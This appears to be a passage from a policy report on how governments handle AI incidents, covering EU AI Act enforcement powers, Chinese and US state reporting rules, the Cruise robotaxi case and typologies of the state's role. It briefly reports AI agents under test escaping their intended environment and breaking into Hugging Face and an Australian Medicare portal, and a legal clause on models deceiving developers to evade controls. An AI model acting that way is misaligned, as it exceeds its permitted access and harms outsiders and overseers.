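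| Correction, withdrawal or recall | Required if the system breaks the rules, but the authority chooses which (Article 79) | Optional (Article 93) |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches; €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities (Article 99) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, including for misleading answers (Article 101) |
| Main dates | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |

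The maximum fine is the higher figure in each pair, so for a large developer the percentage sets the limit. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The figures for high-risk systems come from Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide to the original Act.

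Article 93 uses the word "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of this size. Oddly, the Commission needs an evaluation and "serious and substantiated concern" before it can ask a developer to reduce a risk, while recalling the model, a much harsher step, only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

The Commission's access to a model could be much deeper than METR's was at OpenAI. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows evaluators to demand the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also have the developer switch off logging that would show what they are testing. The regulation doesn't mention interviews with staff, though these may be the best way to learn why a company ignored a warning.

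The same regulation contains the EU's nearest equivalent to the order that took Fable 5 offline. In an urgent case, the Commission may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It must first find a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, so it cannot use this power against a dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule.

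A developer could also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention such measures, and the Commission's mandate was to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. A court might decide that an order to keep a model off the market falls under neither. The Commission would do better to ask legislators for an express power than to find out during an emergency whether it already has one.

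The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers where these are not sufficient. The dialogues are probably quicker, but a developer that gives a wrong answer in one may face no penalty, because the law lists the fine for misleading information together with the fine for failing to answer a formal request. After an incident, the Commission should therefore put its main questions in a formal request, as it may have done with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

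### Models still under test

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company releases a system or model. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, this exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which at first seems to bring the Hugging Face break-in under the Act.

OpenAI's hacking exercise probably doesn't count as real-world testing under the EU AI Act, which defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. OpenAI had meant to keep the exercise inside a closed environment. The test that led to the Medicare break-in fits the definition a little better because OpenAI deliberately gave that agent live internet access, but the company wasn't checking whether a product complied with EU law.

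Even if the exception applied, companies that put a model on the EU market would still have to meet the duties for general-purpose models. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building one of the most advanced models, so officials may hear of a future product months before its release. But this requirement would not have covered the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

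The exemption leaves a serious gap when the system being tested is an agent with internet access. It makes sense for a model that cannot reach anyone, because a regulator has no reason to supervise every experiment. The law could apply the incident duties as soon as a test can affect outsiders, and the other duties only at release.

### China's emergency framework

China treats AI incidents as part of its system for disasters. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need monitoring and prevention, as Zhang and colleagues describe. China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

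1. Prevention and preparedness
2. Monitoring and early warning
3. Response and rescue
4. Recovery and reconstruction

A national standards committee, TC260, applied these phases to generative AI in a guide issued in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. It advises companies to monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time and to review their response after an incident. Because it is guidance, a company that ignores it does not automatically break the law.

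Chinese officials have more power to act on a report than American officials do. China's 2023 rules for generative AI let regulators suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a breach or the breach is serious. In an emergency, governments in China also have broad powers to control the source of a danger and requisition equipment. The 2023 rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a model in internal testing, and European rules mostly don't either.

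Zhang and colleagues say that Chinese regulations require companies to report incidents, although Mengesha and colleagues did not count China among the places with compulsory AI incident reporting. They may differ over which rules count as AI-specific. Since November 2025, China's general cybersecurity rules have given most network operators four hours to report a serious incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. These rules apply to AI companies, but they also apply to other businesses, such as a bank that has an ordinary computer failure.

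Emergency plans have the advantage of covering the public side of the response. The AI Act regulates what a developer must report and fix, but not who restores the electricity or warns hospitals. China's framework assigns such jobs for disasters in general, but Zhang and colleagues find that existing Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security, and that preparation for an AI catastrophe is underdeveloped. They want China to require developers to adopt safety policies tied to dangerous capabilities. Broad emergency powers also leave a company little protection if officials misjudge the danger.

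### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law reserves for events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
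- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Zhang and colleagues argue that the shorter deadline lets the state respond rapidly. An emergency office can quickly organise ambulances and public warnings, but SB 53 doesn't let it order a developer to stop a model. The office can pass reports to other parts of government and must publish anonymised summaries. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report or breaks its own published safety framework, for up to $1 million per violation.

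From 2027, New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version covered events that caused, or raised the risk of, at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Here too, a report does not give officials the power to shut down the model. To do that, an official in either state would need to rely on another law and probably go to court, as Florida's attorney general did.

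Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. Unlike an incident report, an audit can reveal a weak safeguard before anyone gets hurt, and it doesn't depend on the developer noticing that something has gone wrong. This would have been valuable at OpenAI, where nobody noticed the Medicare break-in for almost two months. But an audit only provides information. If the auditor finds that a company's monitoring doesn't work, someone still needs the power to make the company fix it, and officials need to see the finding soon enough to use it.

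### The Cruise accident: a regulator with a permit to suspend

Driverless cars show what happens when a company needs permission to operate, although they are not frontier AI systems. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

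Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it received the full recording only on 13 October. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that staff had tried to show the whole video over a poor internet connection but had not pointed out the dragging.

| Date | Consequence for Cruise | Reason |
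|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends its permits for driverless cars | Both the safety of the cars and misrepresentation |
| November 2023 | Recall of the software in 950 cars | The accident |
| June 2024 | $112,500 penalty from California's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services | Withholding information |
| 30 September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty from the federal road-safety agency | Incomplete crash reports |
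| 14 November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, in a deal that defers prosecution | A false report to the federal agency |

All the fines, about $2.1 million in total, were for what Cruise told or failed to tell officials, not for hitting or dragging the pedestrian. She received a private settlement that news outlets put at between $8 million and $12 million. Fining Cruise for its disclosures makes sense because regulators could compare its reports with the video. Cruise did not cause the first collision, and it would have been difficult to prove that its engineers were careless about what the car did next.

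The permit was far more powerful than the fines because the DMV could stop the cars without persuading a court or waiting for a finding of fault. Cruise then had to satisfy the department before it could resume. The suspension came 22 days after the accident but only 11 days after the DMV says it got the full video. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited the cost and growing competition, so the suspension was probably not the only reason.

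No frontier developer in the United States needs a general permit to run a model, so officials have no such permit to suspend. Requiring a permit for every model would be a heavy burden, and suspending one for a general-purpose assistant would affect far more people than grounding 950 cars did. But governments could easily copy the treatment of false reports. In its first email to Australia, OpenAI wrongly said that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. A penalty for careless statements like this would give a company a reason to check before writing, as long as it could still send an early report marked as incomplete.

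### What fixed rules gain and lose

Fixed rules save time mostly at the start of a response. A developer that knows whom to warn, and by when, is less likely to send its warning twelve weeks late to an inbox meant for tips from the public. The rules do not necessarily get a system shut down sooner. The Commerce Department got Fable 5 offline less than five hours after its letter arrived, much faster than any sequence of deadlines in the AI Act.

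The gain in fairness is clearer. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose when it demands information. Before it fines a developer, it must share its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Anthropic says it got 90 minutes and no written details. Still, a right to be heard does not guarantee equal treatment. The Commission "may" act against a general-purpose model but does not have to, so it could pursue one developer and spare another after similar incidents.

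The main weakness of fixed rules is their definitions, which can leave out serious incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face killed and injured nobody, so it would not count as a loss of control under California's SB 53. It might count as deception of the developer, but OpenAI could dispute almost every word of that clause. Adam Raine's death also seems to fall outside the law, since a chatbot that talks to a suicidal teenager is not obviously out of its developer's control. The EU's definition includes infringements of fundamental rights and deaths that a system causes indirectly, so it could cover both Grok's images and a death like Raine's, but it would exclude most near misses.

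Legislators could widen the definitions, but very wide ones would generate more reports than a small office could handle. A better approach is to keep narrow triggers for urgent reports and heavy duties, and to give officials other powers that do not depend on those triggers. The AI Act partly does this, since Articles 79 and 93 let officials act on a danger even if nobody had to report it. SB 53 has the narrow trigger but does not give officials the wider power.

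Officials still have to learn about the danger. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) studied 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Developers could be required to file a short, confidential report, perhaps every three months, on any test in which an agent left its intended environment. This would take little work. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May 2026 but did not break into anything until July, so a report due by the end of June could have alerted a regulator before the break-ins.

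## Classifications of the state's role in technology policy

Laws such as the AI Act define officials' powers after an incident, but not what broader role the state should play in the technology. Scholars of innovation policy have worked on that question for decades, studying how governments fund, buy, promote and restrict new technologies, usually without accidents in mind. Their classifications could still be useful after an accident if identifying the state's role first made it easier to choose between responses such as an investigation and a shutdown.

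### Fixing markets or creating them

*The Roles of the State in the Governance of Socio-Technical Systems' Transformation* (Borrás and Edler, 2020) traces the debate over the state's role in technology policy back to the 1950s. One side thinks the state should correct *market failures*, in which private firms produce too little of something useful or too much of something harmful. For example, a company may avoid basic research because competitors would benefit from it without paying. On this view, the state reacts to a problem that already exists. The other side wants the state to create new markets and direct technology towards social goals.

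The economist Mariana Mazzucato is closely associated with the second view. Her *entrepreneurial state* takes risks on new technology instead of waiting for private investors. One of her examples is Apple's iPad, which relied on inventions that the US government had promoted.

Borrás and Edler think this choice between fixing and creating markets is too simple because it implies that the state is a single actor that stands outside the technology and decides how much to intervene. In practice, a government acts among companies, users and campaigners who have powers of their own, and its departments may disagree. If one ministry pays for trials of driverless buses while another refuses to allow them on the road, neither "fixing" nor "creating" describes that government well. Borrás and Edler therefore ask which roles the state plays, using "state" to mean government action at any level, from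 a city council upwards.

### Two questions and four governance modes

Borrás and Edler study *socio-technical systems*. Each is roughly a technology together with the people, organisations and rules involved in making and using it. They classify these systems by whether the state or others drive change, and by whether a few actors dominate or power is spread out. This gives four *governance modes*, and they illustrate each with one technology.

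| | The state drives change | Companies or other non-state actors drive change |
|---|---|---|
| A few actors dominate | *Command and control*: nuclear power | *Oligopoly*: automated vehicles |
| Nobody dominates | *Primus inter pares* (first among equals): smart cities | *Self-regulation*: cryptocurrencies |

Nuclear plants cost so much, and take so long to recover that cost, that most of the companies running them are state-owned and subsidised. The state also decides what counts as safe. In smart cities, which use sensors and data to run services such as transport, local governments pay much of the cost and make the final decisions but depend on private suppliers. A few large software and car companies lead the development of automated vehicles. No single group leads cryptocurrencies, since software developers, exchanges, buyers, celebrity promoters and the "miners" who validate transactions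 all have some influence.

Borrás and Edler class automated vehicles under the oligopoly mode because companies decide how the technology develops, even though those companies need official permission to test on public roads. The mode therefore does not measure how strictly a government regulates. Frontier AI would presumably fall under the same mode, since a handful of companies lead it.

### Capabilities, instruments and legitimacy

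Two questions give only a rough picture, so Borrás and Edler also examine each system under three headings, which they call pillars. These come from their earlier book, *The governance of socio-technical systems* (2014), which presents them as the "who", "how" and "why" of governance.

- *Capabilities*: who has the knowledge, money and equipment to bring about change or block it?
- *Instruments*: how do they influence change? Laws and subsidies count, but so do companies' technical standards and publicity campaigns.
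- *Legitimacy*: do people accept the results and the way decisions are made, and how do opponents resist?

Nuclear power shows why the third heading matters. The state has the money, experts and legal authority to act, but protest movements can mobilise public opinion, and Borrás and Edler conclude that what the state can do depends heavily on whether people accept it. Automated vehicles had met much less resistance when Borrás and Edler wrote. About a third of people in surveys were in favour, a third were undecided and a third were sceptical, and the sceptics had hardly organised. This weaker resistance probably gave companies and road authorities more freedom to experiment.

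### The thirteen roles

Borrás and Edler identified thirteen roles of the state by comparing the four technologies. The table's last column gives their ranking of how *transformative* each role is, meaning how far the state deliberately pushes the system in a direction it considers desirable.

| Role | What the state does | Technologies | Transformative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Monitors developments | Cryptocurrencies | Least |
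| Warner | Identifies risks and tells people about them | Cryptocurrencies | Least |
| Mitigator | Actively tries to reduce negative effects | Cryptocurrencies | Not ranked |
| Opportunist | Uses the new technology for its own benefit | Cryptocurrencies | Partly |
| Facilitator | Makes it easier for others to bring about change | Smart cities, automated vehicles | Most |
| Lead-user | Helps to create a market by buying early and co-designing the product | Smart cities | Most |
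| Enabler of societal engagement | Encourages affected groups to help choose the direction of change | Smart cities | Partly |
| Gatekeeper | Controls access, and so opens or closes room for experiments | Smart cities, automated vehicles | Partly |
| Promoter | Champions a change | Smart cities, automated vehicles, nuclear power | Most |
| Moderator | Arbitrates or negotiates between groups that disagree about the direction | Nuclear power | Partly |
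| Initiator | Spots an opportunity early and puts its own knowledge and resources into it | Smart cities, nuclear power | Most |
| Guarantor | Secures operations against financial, safety or security risks | Nuclear power | Most |
| Watchdog | Makes sure that others comply with agreed rules | Nuclear power | Least |

Some of these roles are easy to confuse. Suppose a city wants driverless shuttle buses. The city is a promoter when its mayor campaigns for them, a facilitator when its planners redraw traffic zones to suit them, and a gatekeeper when its officials decide which company may use the roads. It is a lead-user if it orders the first ten buses and helps to design them. If its inspectors fine the operator for breaking safety rules, it is also a watchdog.

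Borrás and Edler expect mixtures like this. In the abstract of the version published in *Research Policy* (2020), they stress that states exercise influence through specific mixes of roles, which the governance mode can help or constrain. They say little in the preprint, though, about what happens when the roles conflict. For example, the city's mayor may not want its inspectors to look too closely at buses she has spent two years promoting. According to ISRF's *States of transition*, which introduces Peter Newell's 2025 book on environmental policy, scholars often neglect such tensions between the things a state does at the same time.

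### What the ranking measures

The five most transformative roles are facilitator, lead-user, promoter, guarantor and initiator. Borrás and Edler argue that in all five the state is proactive and has a direction in mind. In the middle group the state is engaged, but its direction is unclear or could go either way. A gatekeeper, for instance, can let a technology in or keep it out. Observer, warner and watchdog are the least transformative roles because the state mostly watches or reacts, sets no direction, or opposes the change.

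A low rank is therefore not a criticism. A watchdog ranks below a promoter because it enforces existing norms and does not steer the industry in a new direction, but catching a cracked reactor vessel may do more good than getting another reactor built.

Even on its own terms, the ranking seems to underrate watchdogs. Borrás and Edler say that stricter safety requirements are the main reason nuclear plants have become so expensive, and list cost among the technology's main problems. A watchdog that enforces those requirements has greatly changed what kind of industry nuclear power can be. Borrás and Edler could answer that the higher cost was a side effect and that only deliberate steering counts as transformative. That fits their definition, but it makes the ranking depend more on what a government intends than on what it achieves.

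The preprint puts the mitigator in none of its three groups, and Borrás and Edler do not explain why. It may be an oversight. The mitigator probably fits best in the middle group, because their definition says it acts "actively", unlike an observer, but reducing side effects doesn't by itself set a direction for the technology. The omission matters to anyone interested in accidents, because the mitigator is the only role whose definition is about reducing a technology's negative effects.

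### The limits that Borrás and Edler set out

Borrás and Edler call their paper a "pre-study", an early attempt to form concepts for a subject with little theory. They relied mainly on published literature and asked fourteen experts to check the case descriptions. They studied only one technology for each governance mode, which they chose because it seemed to fit. If the state behaves differently towards nuclear power and cryptocurrencies, the reason may be the governance mode, the age of the industry, or the fact that only nuclear power can contaminate a region.

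For the same reason, a role's absence from one of the cases is weak evidence that the state did not play it. Borrás and Edler list the watchdog only under nuclear power, but they also report that several governments were already enforcing financial rules on cryptocurrency exchanges, which seems to meet their definition of a watchdog.

They also acknowledge that roles vary between countries, over time and between levels of government, and that one paper cannot cover all this variation. They add that a government may lack the staff or skills to carry out its plans, that it may hold back change by accident, and that transformation can make things worse.

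Borrás and Edler suggest that policymakers think about the state's roles before they choose specific instruments. A government would first work out who drives the technology, how they do it, and what the public will accept. It would then decide which roles to take on, and only after that choose between subsidies, permits or fines and divide the work among its departments. This approach is sensible for long-term planning, such as a city's ten-year transport plan, but Borrás and Edler don't present it as a procedure for emergencies.

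### What national AI strategies promise

#### Four types of state

Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, applied similar ideas to the AI strategies that 22 countries and the EU had published by the end of 2020. Their classification also starts with two questions, but different ones: whether the government intervenes strongly or weakly, and whether it concentrates on stimulating AI or controlling its risks.

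| | Stimulating AI | Controlling its risks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong intervention | Entrepreneurial state | Regulatory state |
| Weak intervention | Market-oriented state | Self-regulation-promoting state |

They found 1,829 policy measures in the strategies and sorted them into nine categories, such as direct regulation, public investment, networks and certificates. They then worked out which mix of measures to expect from each type of state. They expected a regulatory state, for example, to have more laws, oversight bodies and monitoring than average, but fewer networks. They scored each strategy from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembled each type of state. A score above 0.5 counted as at least a slight resemblance.

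Thirteen strategies resembled the entrepreneurial state and thirteen the regulatory state; ten resembled both. China's strategy scored 0.71 on the entrepreneurial type and 0.75 on the regulatory type. Six others, including the American strategy, combined the market-oriented and self-regulation-promoting types. Djeffal and colleagues conclude that governments do not have to choose between promoting AI and regulating it. On their evidence, the main division is between governments that plan to do a lot of both and those that plan to hold back.

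A strategy counts as "regulatory" here if it has many rules compared with other strategies. Across all 23 strategies, direct public investments outnumbered direct regulations by about five to one (816 to 158), so a government could count as a regulatory state while planning to put much more effort into developing AI than into restraining it.

Djeffal and colleagues also found that about 22% of the measures concerned public responsibility for AI's effects on society, such as protecting rights or consulting those affected. The share varied widely between countries but had little connection with the type of state, so a government that regulates more does not necessarily give more attention to AI's social effects.

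A weakness of counting measures is that a major statute and a small public information campaign may each count once. Djeffal and colleagues also warn that a government may act differently from its strategy, and they give the United States as an example. The 2026 order that took Fable 5 offline supports their warning. The American strategy most closely matched the market-oriented state, at 0.58, but the order was hardly a market-oriented measure.

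#### Development, control and promotion

Papyshev and Yarime (2023), in *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence*, studied 31 national strategies published between 2017 and 2021. They first read the texts and identified thirteen functions of the state. The number is the same as in Borrás and Edler's list, but these are areas of policy, such as research, ethics, data and human capital. They then grouped the functions under three themes:

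- *Development*: the state uses research, infrastructure and its own services to lead AI in a chosen direction.
- *Control*: the state concentrates on regulation, ethics, data and national security.
- *Promotion*: the state supports education, companies and international cooperation, and leaves most of the initiative to the private sector.

They also checked their own reading with topic modelling, in which software looks for groups of words that tend to appear together. The final classification averages the two results. In Lithuania's strategy, they assigned 20% of the functions to development and 40% each to control and promotion. The software gave 34% for development, 29% for control and 35% for promotion. The averages are 27%, 34.5% and 37.5%, so Lithuania falls in the promotion group by three percentage points.

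Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and several formerly communist countries in Europe emphasised development. Most EU countries emphasised control, while the United States, Britain, Ireland, India and five others, including Lithuania, emphasised promotion. Every strategy contained all three themes, and margins as small as Lithuania's suggest that some labels would have changed if the researchers had grouped the functions slightly differently.

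The two studies classify Russia differently. Papyshev and Yarime put it among the countries where the state leads development, but Djeffal and colleagues found that its strategy most resembled the self-regulation-promoting state, with a score of 0.68. Both could be right, because a government can direct money and state-owned companies towards AI while leaving the companies to write their own rules, a combination that no single label describes well.

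Papyshev and Yarime also compare their three groups with Borrás and Edler's governance modes, and match the control group, which consists mostly of EU countries, with command and control. This match is misleading because command and control, in Borrás and Edler's scheme, means that the state drives the technology, as it does with nuclear power. The EU regulates AI that private companies develop, many of them American, so its role is much closer to that of a road authority dealing with automated vehicles. Papyshev and Yarime themselves accept that states in this group do not build most of the technology.

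### How international documents describe the state

Inga Ulnicane, in *The roles of government and power asymmetries*, thinks it is important to ask which roles governments play in AI, as well as the more common question of whether they should do more or less. A government may be a regulator, risk manager, funder, buyer or enabler of public participation, and a large budget for one role does not replace the others.

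Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues analysed 49 policy documents on AI in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*. According to Papyshev and Yarime's summary, the documents gave the state a fairly wide range of Borrás and Edler's roles: promoting and facilitating AI, guaranteeing safety, and moderating public debate about benefits and risks.

More recent OECD documents on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots and image generators, give the state a narrower range of roles. In *Beyond the regulatory state*, Ulnicane finds that they present the state mostly as a risk mitigator, a safety guarantor and an observer. They pay little attention to the technology's purpose or to whether the public has a say in it. In her view, this leaves the power of a few large technology companies intact. Ulnicane (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Governance fix* about the first AI safety summit,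 which Britain hosted in 2023, and the G7's work on generative AI.

Her criticism is reasonable as a comment on what governments chose to discuss. People who use chatbots every day had little influence on these documents, and a government that thinks only about managing risks may never ask whether it wants a particular product at all. But a summit on AI safety will naturally produce documents about safety. In addition, the OECD advises governments and cannot give orders to companies, so its reports are limited evidence of how its members would behave.

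The three roles she found also fit poorly into Borrás and Edler's ranking, which puts the guarantor in the most transformative group and the observer in the least, and doesn't include the mitigator. This may be partly because "guarantor" has two meanings. In nuclear power, a state can guarantee the industry's survival by subsidising its insurance, whereas a "safety guarantor" in AI policy presumably protects the public.

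### Plans and responses

None of these AI studies examines what a government did after an AI system harmed someone. Both Djeffal and colleagues and Papyshev and Yarime used national strategies, and Ulnicane used policy reports and summit documents. Officials usually write such texts over months, with time to consult other departments and no particular victim or company to deal with. The texts also tend to present a government as it wants to be seen.

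Borrás and Edler come slightly closer to the subject, because one of their four cases mentions the Fukushima nuclear accident and another mentions a 2016 hack in which more than 11,000 cryptocurrency investors lost their money. But they treat both events as damaging public trust in a technology. They do not compare how governments responded, or ask why one might close its reactors after Fukushima while another only inspects them.

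## What the roles show and miss when applied to the cases

None of these studies applied the roles to a government responding to an accident, but the cases of 2025 and 2026 make this possible. A role can help officials choose a response only if it fits some responses and excludes others. If it fits a fine and a shutdown equally well, for example, it doesn't help them choose between the two. The responses it fits should also resemble each other in some way that matters to the choice.

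The table lists twelve responses from the AI cases and two from the Cruise robotaxi accident, each with every role whose definition it fits. These assignments are a new reading of Borrás and Edler's definitions, and other readers could reasonably assign a few roles differently.

| Response | Kind | Roles that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily block Grok | Direct intervention | Gatekeeper, mitigator |
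| Ofcom investigates X and negotiates limits on Grok | Investigative | Watchdog, mitigator |
| Virginia and Oregon sue SpaceX over Grok | Regulatory | Watchdog, mitigator |
| The EU bans AI systems that make intimate images without consent | Regulatory | Gatekeeper, mitigator |
| American officials leave Adam Raine's death to a private lawsuit | Liability | None clearly |
| Florida asks a court to restrict OpenAI | Direct intervention | Watchdog, mitigator; gatekeeper if the judge agrees |
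| The Defense Department hires xAI days after Grok's antisemitic posts | Procurement | Opportunist |
| The Defense Department excludes Anthropic | Procurement | Gatekeeper, guarantor |
| The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Direct intervention | Gatekeeper, mitigator |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Investigative | Watchdog, mitigator |
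| Britain's data regulator monitors the Hugging Face incident | Short of an investigation | Observer |
| Australia plans a regulator and compulsory incident reports | Regulatory | Mitigator; watchdog once the regulator exists |
| California suspends Cruise's permits | Direct intervention | Gatekeeper, watchdog, mitigator |
| Agencies fine Cruise over its accident reports | Regulatory | Watchdog |

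Several of these responses followed little or no proven damage, and the exclusion of Anthropic followed a contract dispute. Readers can therefore use the table to test whether the roles distinguish between government actions, but not to determine which role would suit a catastrophe.

### Roles that cover too much

The mitigator role, in which a government tries to reduce a technology's negative effects, fits nine of the fourteen responses. In the other five, officials hired a supplier, excluded one over contract terms, watched, punished false reports, or left the matter to a family's lawyers. Calling a government a mitigator means little more than that it tried to reduce harm from a product. Almost everyone wants that after an accident, but people disagree about how to do it.

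The gatekeeper role is more selective, with five clear matches, but these have little in common except that each closed off access to something. A national block works through local internet providers and affects one country. The Commerce Department's order depended on Anthropic complying and cut off users everywhere, while California suspended a permit that Cruise already needed. An official who decides to act as a gatekeeper still has to find out which of these powers she holds, who would carry out the order, and how many people would lose access to the product.

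The watchdog role, making sure that others follow agreed rules, covers the whole process of enforcement. The FTC's demands for documents come near the start of that process and have not yet required OpenAI to change anything. The Cruise fines come at the end, as final penalties. The role doesn't help a regulator judge whether it has enough evidence to move from one stage to the next.

Even combinations of roles do not distinguish between different kinds of response. "Gatekeeper and mitigator" describes a temporary block in Jakarta, a lasting EU statute and an emergency export order. "Watchdog and mitigator" describes both an investigation by Ofcom and a lawsuit by Virginia.

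Reading the definitions differently would not help much either. The table lists the guarantor only for the exclusion of Anthropic, because the Defense Department claimed to be securing its own operations. If "operations" meant anything that a security risk might threaten, the guarantor would also fit the Commerce order, the planned Australian regulator and perhaps the permit suspension. It would then fit too many responses, as the mitigator does. A stricter reading would leave more responses without any role.

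The roles could help officials with one distinction, between punishing a breach and removing a danger, which call for different evidence. A watchdog needs an existing rule that somebody may have broken, but a gatekeeper can act without one. Anthropic had broken no known rule when Commerce restricted Fable 5, so only the gatekeeper role fits that order. Both roles fit Cruise's suspension, because California acted on the danger of the cars as well as on what it regarded as misrepresentation.

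### Responses and positions that have no role

The lead-user role fits neither case well, although it seems the natural one for a government that buys AI. A lead-user helps to create a market, but companies were already selling chatbots in large numbers when xAI was hired, and a departing buyer does the reverse of creating a market. The opportunist, a state that uses a new technology for its own benefit, better fits the hiring of xAI. The best available labels for the exclusion of Anthropic are gatekeeper and guarantor, but neither covers the fact that the department's influence came from being a customer.

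Private lawsuits are even harder to match to a role. Borrás and Edler cite two meanings of "government", one that includes the courts and one that covers only the executive. If the courts count, they resemble the *moderator* because they arbitrate between groups that disagree. But the moderator is defined by disagreement over the direction of a technology, while Raine's parents want compensation for a death and a finding of fault.

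An Australian dispute over copyright is much closer to what the definition describes. *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, from Czech Television's ČT24, reports that the government refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law when they train models, so the companies have to negotiate licences with Australian rights holders. Developers and rights holders disagree about how the industry should grow, and the government set the terms on which they bargain, without anyone having to prove that a product killed someone.

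A court that finds a company negligent also acts a little like a watchdog, since the duty to take reasonable care is an agreed rule. But a watchdog "actively" ensures compliance, while a civil court waits for someone to sue. If the courts don't count as part of the state, private litigation is what happens when the state takes no role. Taking no role is a common option for governments, so leaving it out is a serious gap in a list meant to describe what states do.

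The list has no role for the state as a victim, as when an agent breaks into a government server. All thirteen definitions describe something the state does, such as monitoring, promoting or arbitrating. Yet being the victim shaped what Australia knew and where its interests lay.

Borrás and Edler claim to have found "at least" thirteen roles, so one could probably add "victim" as a fourteenth. It would be a different sort of entry, though, because it describes a position that a government finds itself in, and a government in that position can still play any of the other roles.

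### What the governance mode predicts

The two most common roles in the fourteen responses are the mitigator, which Borrás and Edler listed only under cryptocurrencies, and the watchdog, which they listed only under nuclear power. The responses also include five clear cases of gatekeeping but none of facilitating or promoting. If the roles depended mainly on who drives a technology, frontier AI should attract the same ones as automated vehicles, namely gatekeeper, facilitator and promoter, none of which is mainly concerned with harm.

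The prediction fails even for automated vehicles once there has been an accident. California acted partly as a watchdog in its treatment of Cruise. When discussing these vehicles, Borrás and Edler mention the state's power to define road safety and liability, but they treat it as a reason to call the state a gatekeeper. They were writing about how the technology reaches the roads, and at that stage permission to run a trial matters more than who pays for an injury.

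Ulnicane also connects roles with who drives the technology, but reaches a different conclusion. She thinks the roles she found in OECD documents on generative AI (risk mitigator, safety guarantor and observer) largely fit an industry led by private companies. Borrás and Edler found three different roles for automated vehicles, an industry that private companies also lead. Knowing that a few firms dominate frontier AI therefore does little to help predict what a government will do after one of their products causes harm.

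The mode is more useful for predicting whether an order will work. The Fable 5 order worked because one company controlled the model, whereas power over an open-weight model is widely spread, as it is with cryptocurrencies. But how widely power is spread depends on how the developer released each model, so two frontier models can differ completely even though they belong to the same industry.

### Conflicts, gaps and coordination

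The roles are much better at exposing conflicts within a government, most clearly in Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants AI to keep its "social license" while the country gains the investment, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. His government was therefore promoting the industry it was investigating.

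The government was also partly investigating itself. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists Services Australia, which runs the portal that the agent broke into, among the bodies that carried out the rapid review. The agency had to be involved because it had the evidence, but its conduct was also in question. HeadTopics reports that the agency took four days in September to investigate the break-in and report it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency. Someone who wrote down each body's role before the review began would have seen the problem, and could have asked Services Australia to give evidence without helping to run the review.

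The American federal government had a similar conflict because it was Anthropic's customer, its opponent in court and the authority that restricted its models. A list of roles can't establish whether the Pentagon dispute influenced the Fable 5 order, but it shows why people asked.

Going through all thirteen roles also shows that none of the fourteen responses was mainly a public warning, although a *warner* needs less evidence than a court and usually less legal power than a regulator. A health ministry could tell parents within a day that a chatbot may respond badly to a suicidal teenager, without deciding whether the chatbot caused a particular death. The roles also reveal a gap in the division into investigative, direct, regulatory, liability and procurement responses, which has no category for such a warning.

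Another neglected role is the *enabler of societal engagement*, in which a government brings affected people into decisions about a technology's direction. The closest example is the European Commission's invitation to comment on its guidelines for the ban on undressing apps, a modest form of participation that came after legislators had settled the ban. The 2026 cases give some support to Ulnicane's concern about the power of large AI companies, since officials negotiated mostly with developers. Still, public participation is better suited to writing permanent rules than to urgent decisions, such as whether to stop an agent that is attacking a hospital.

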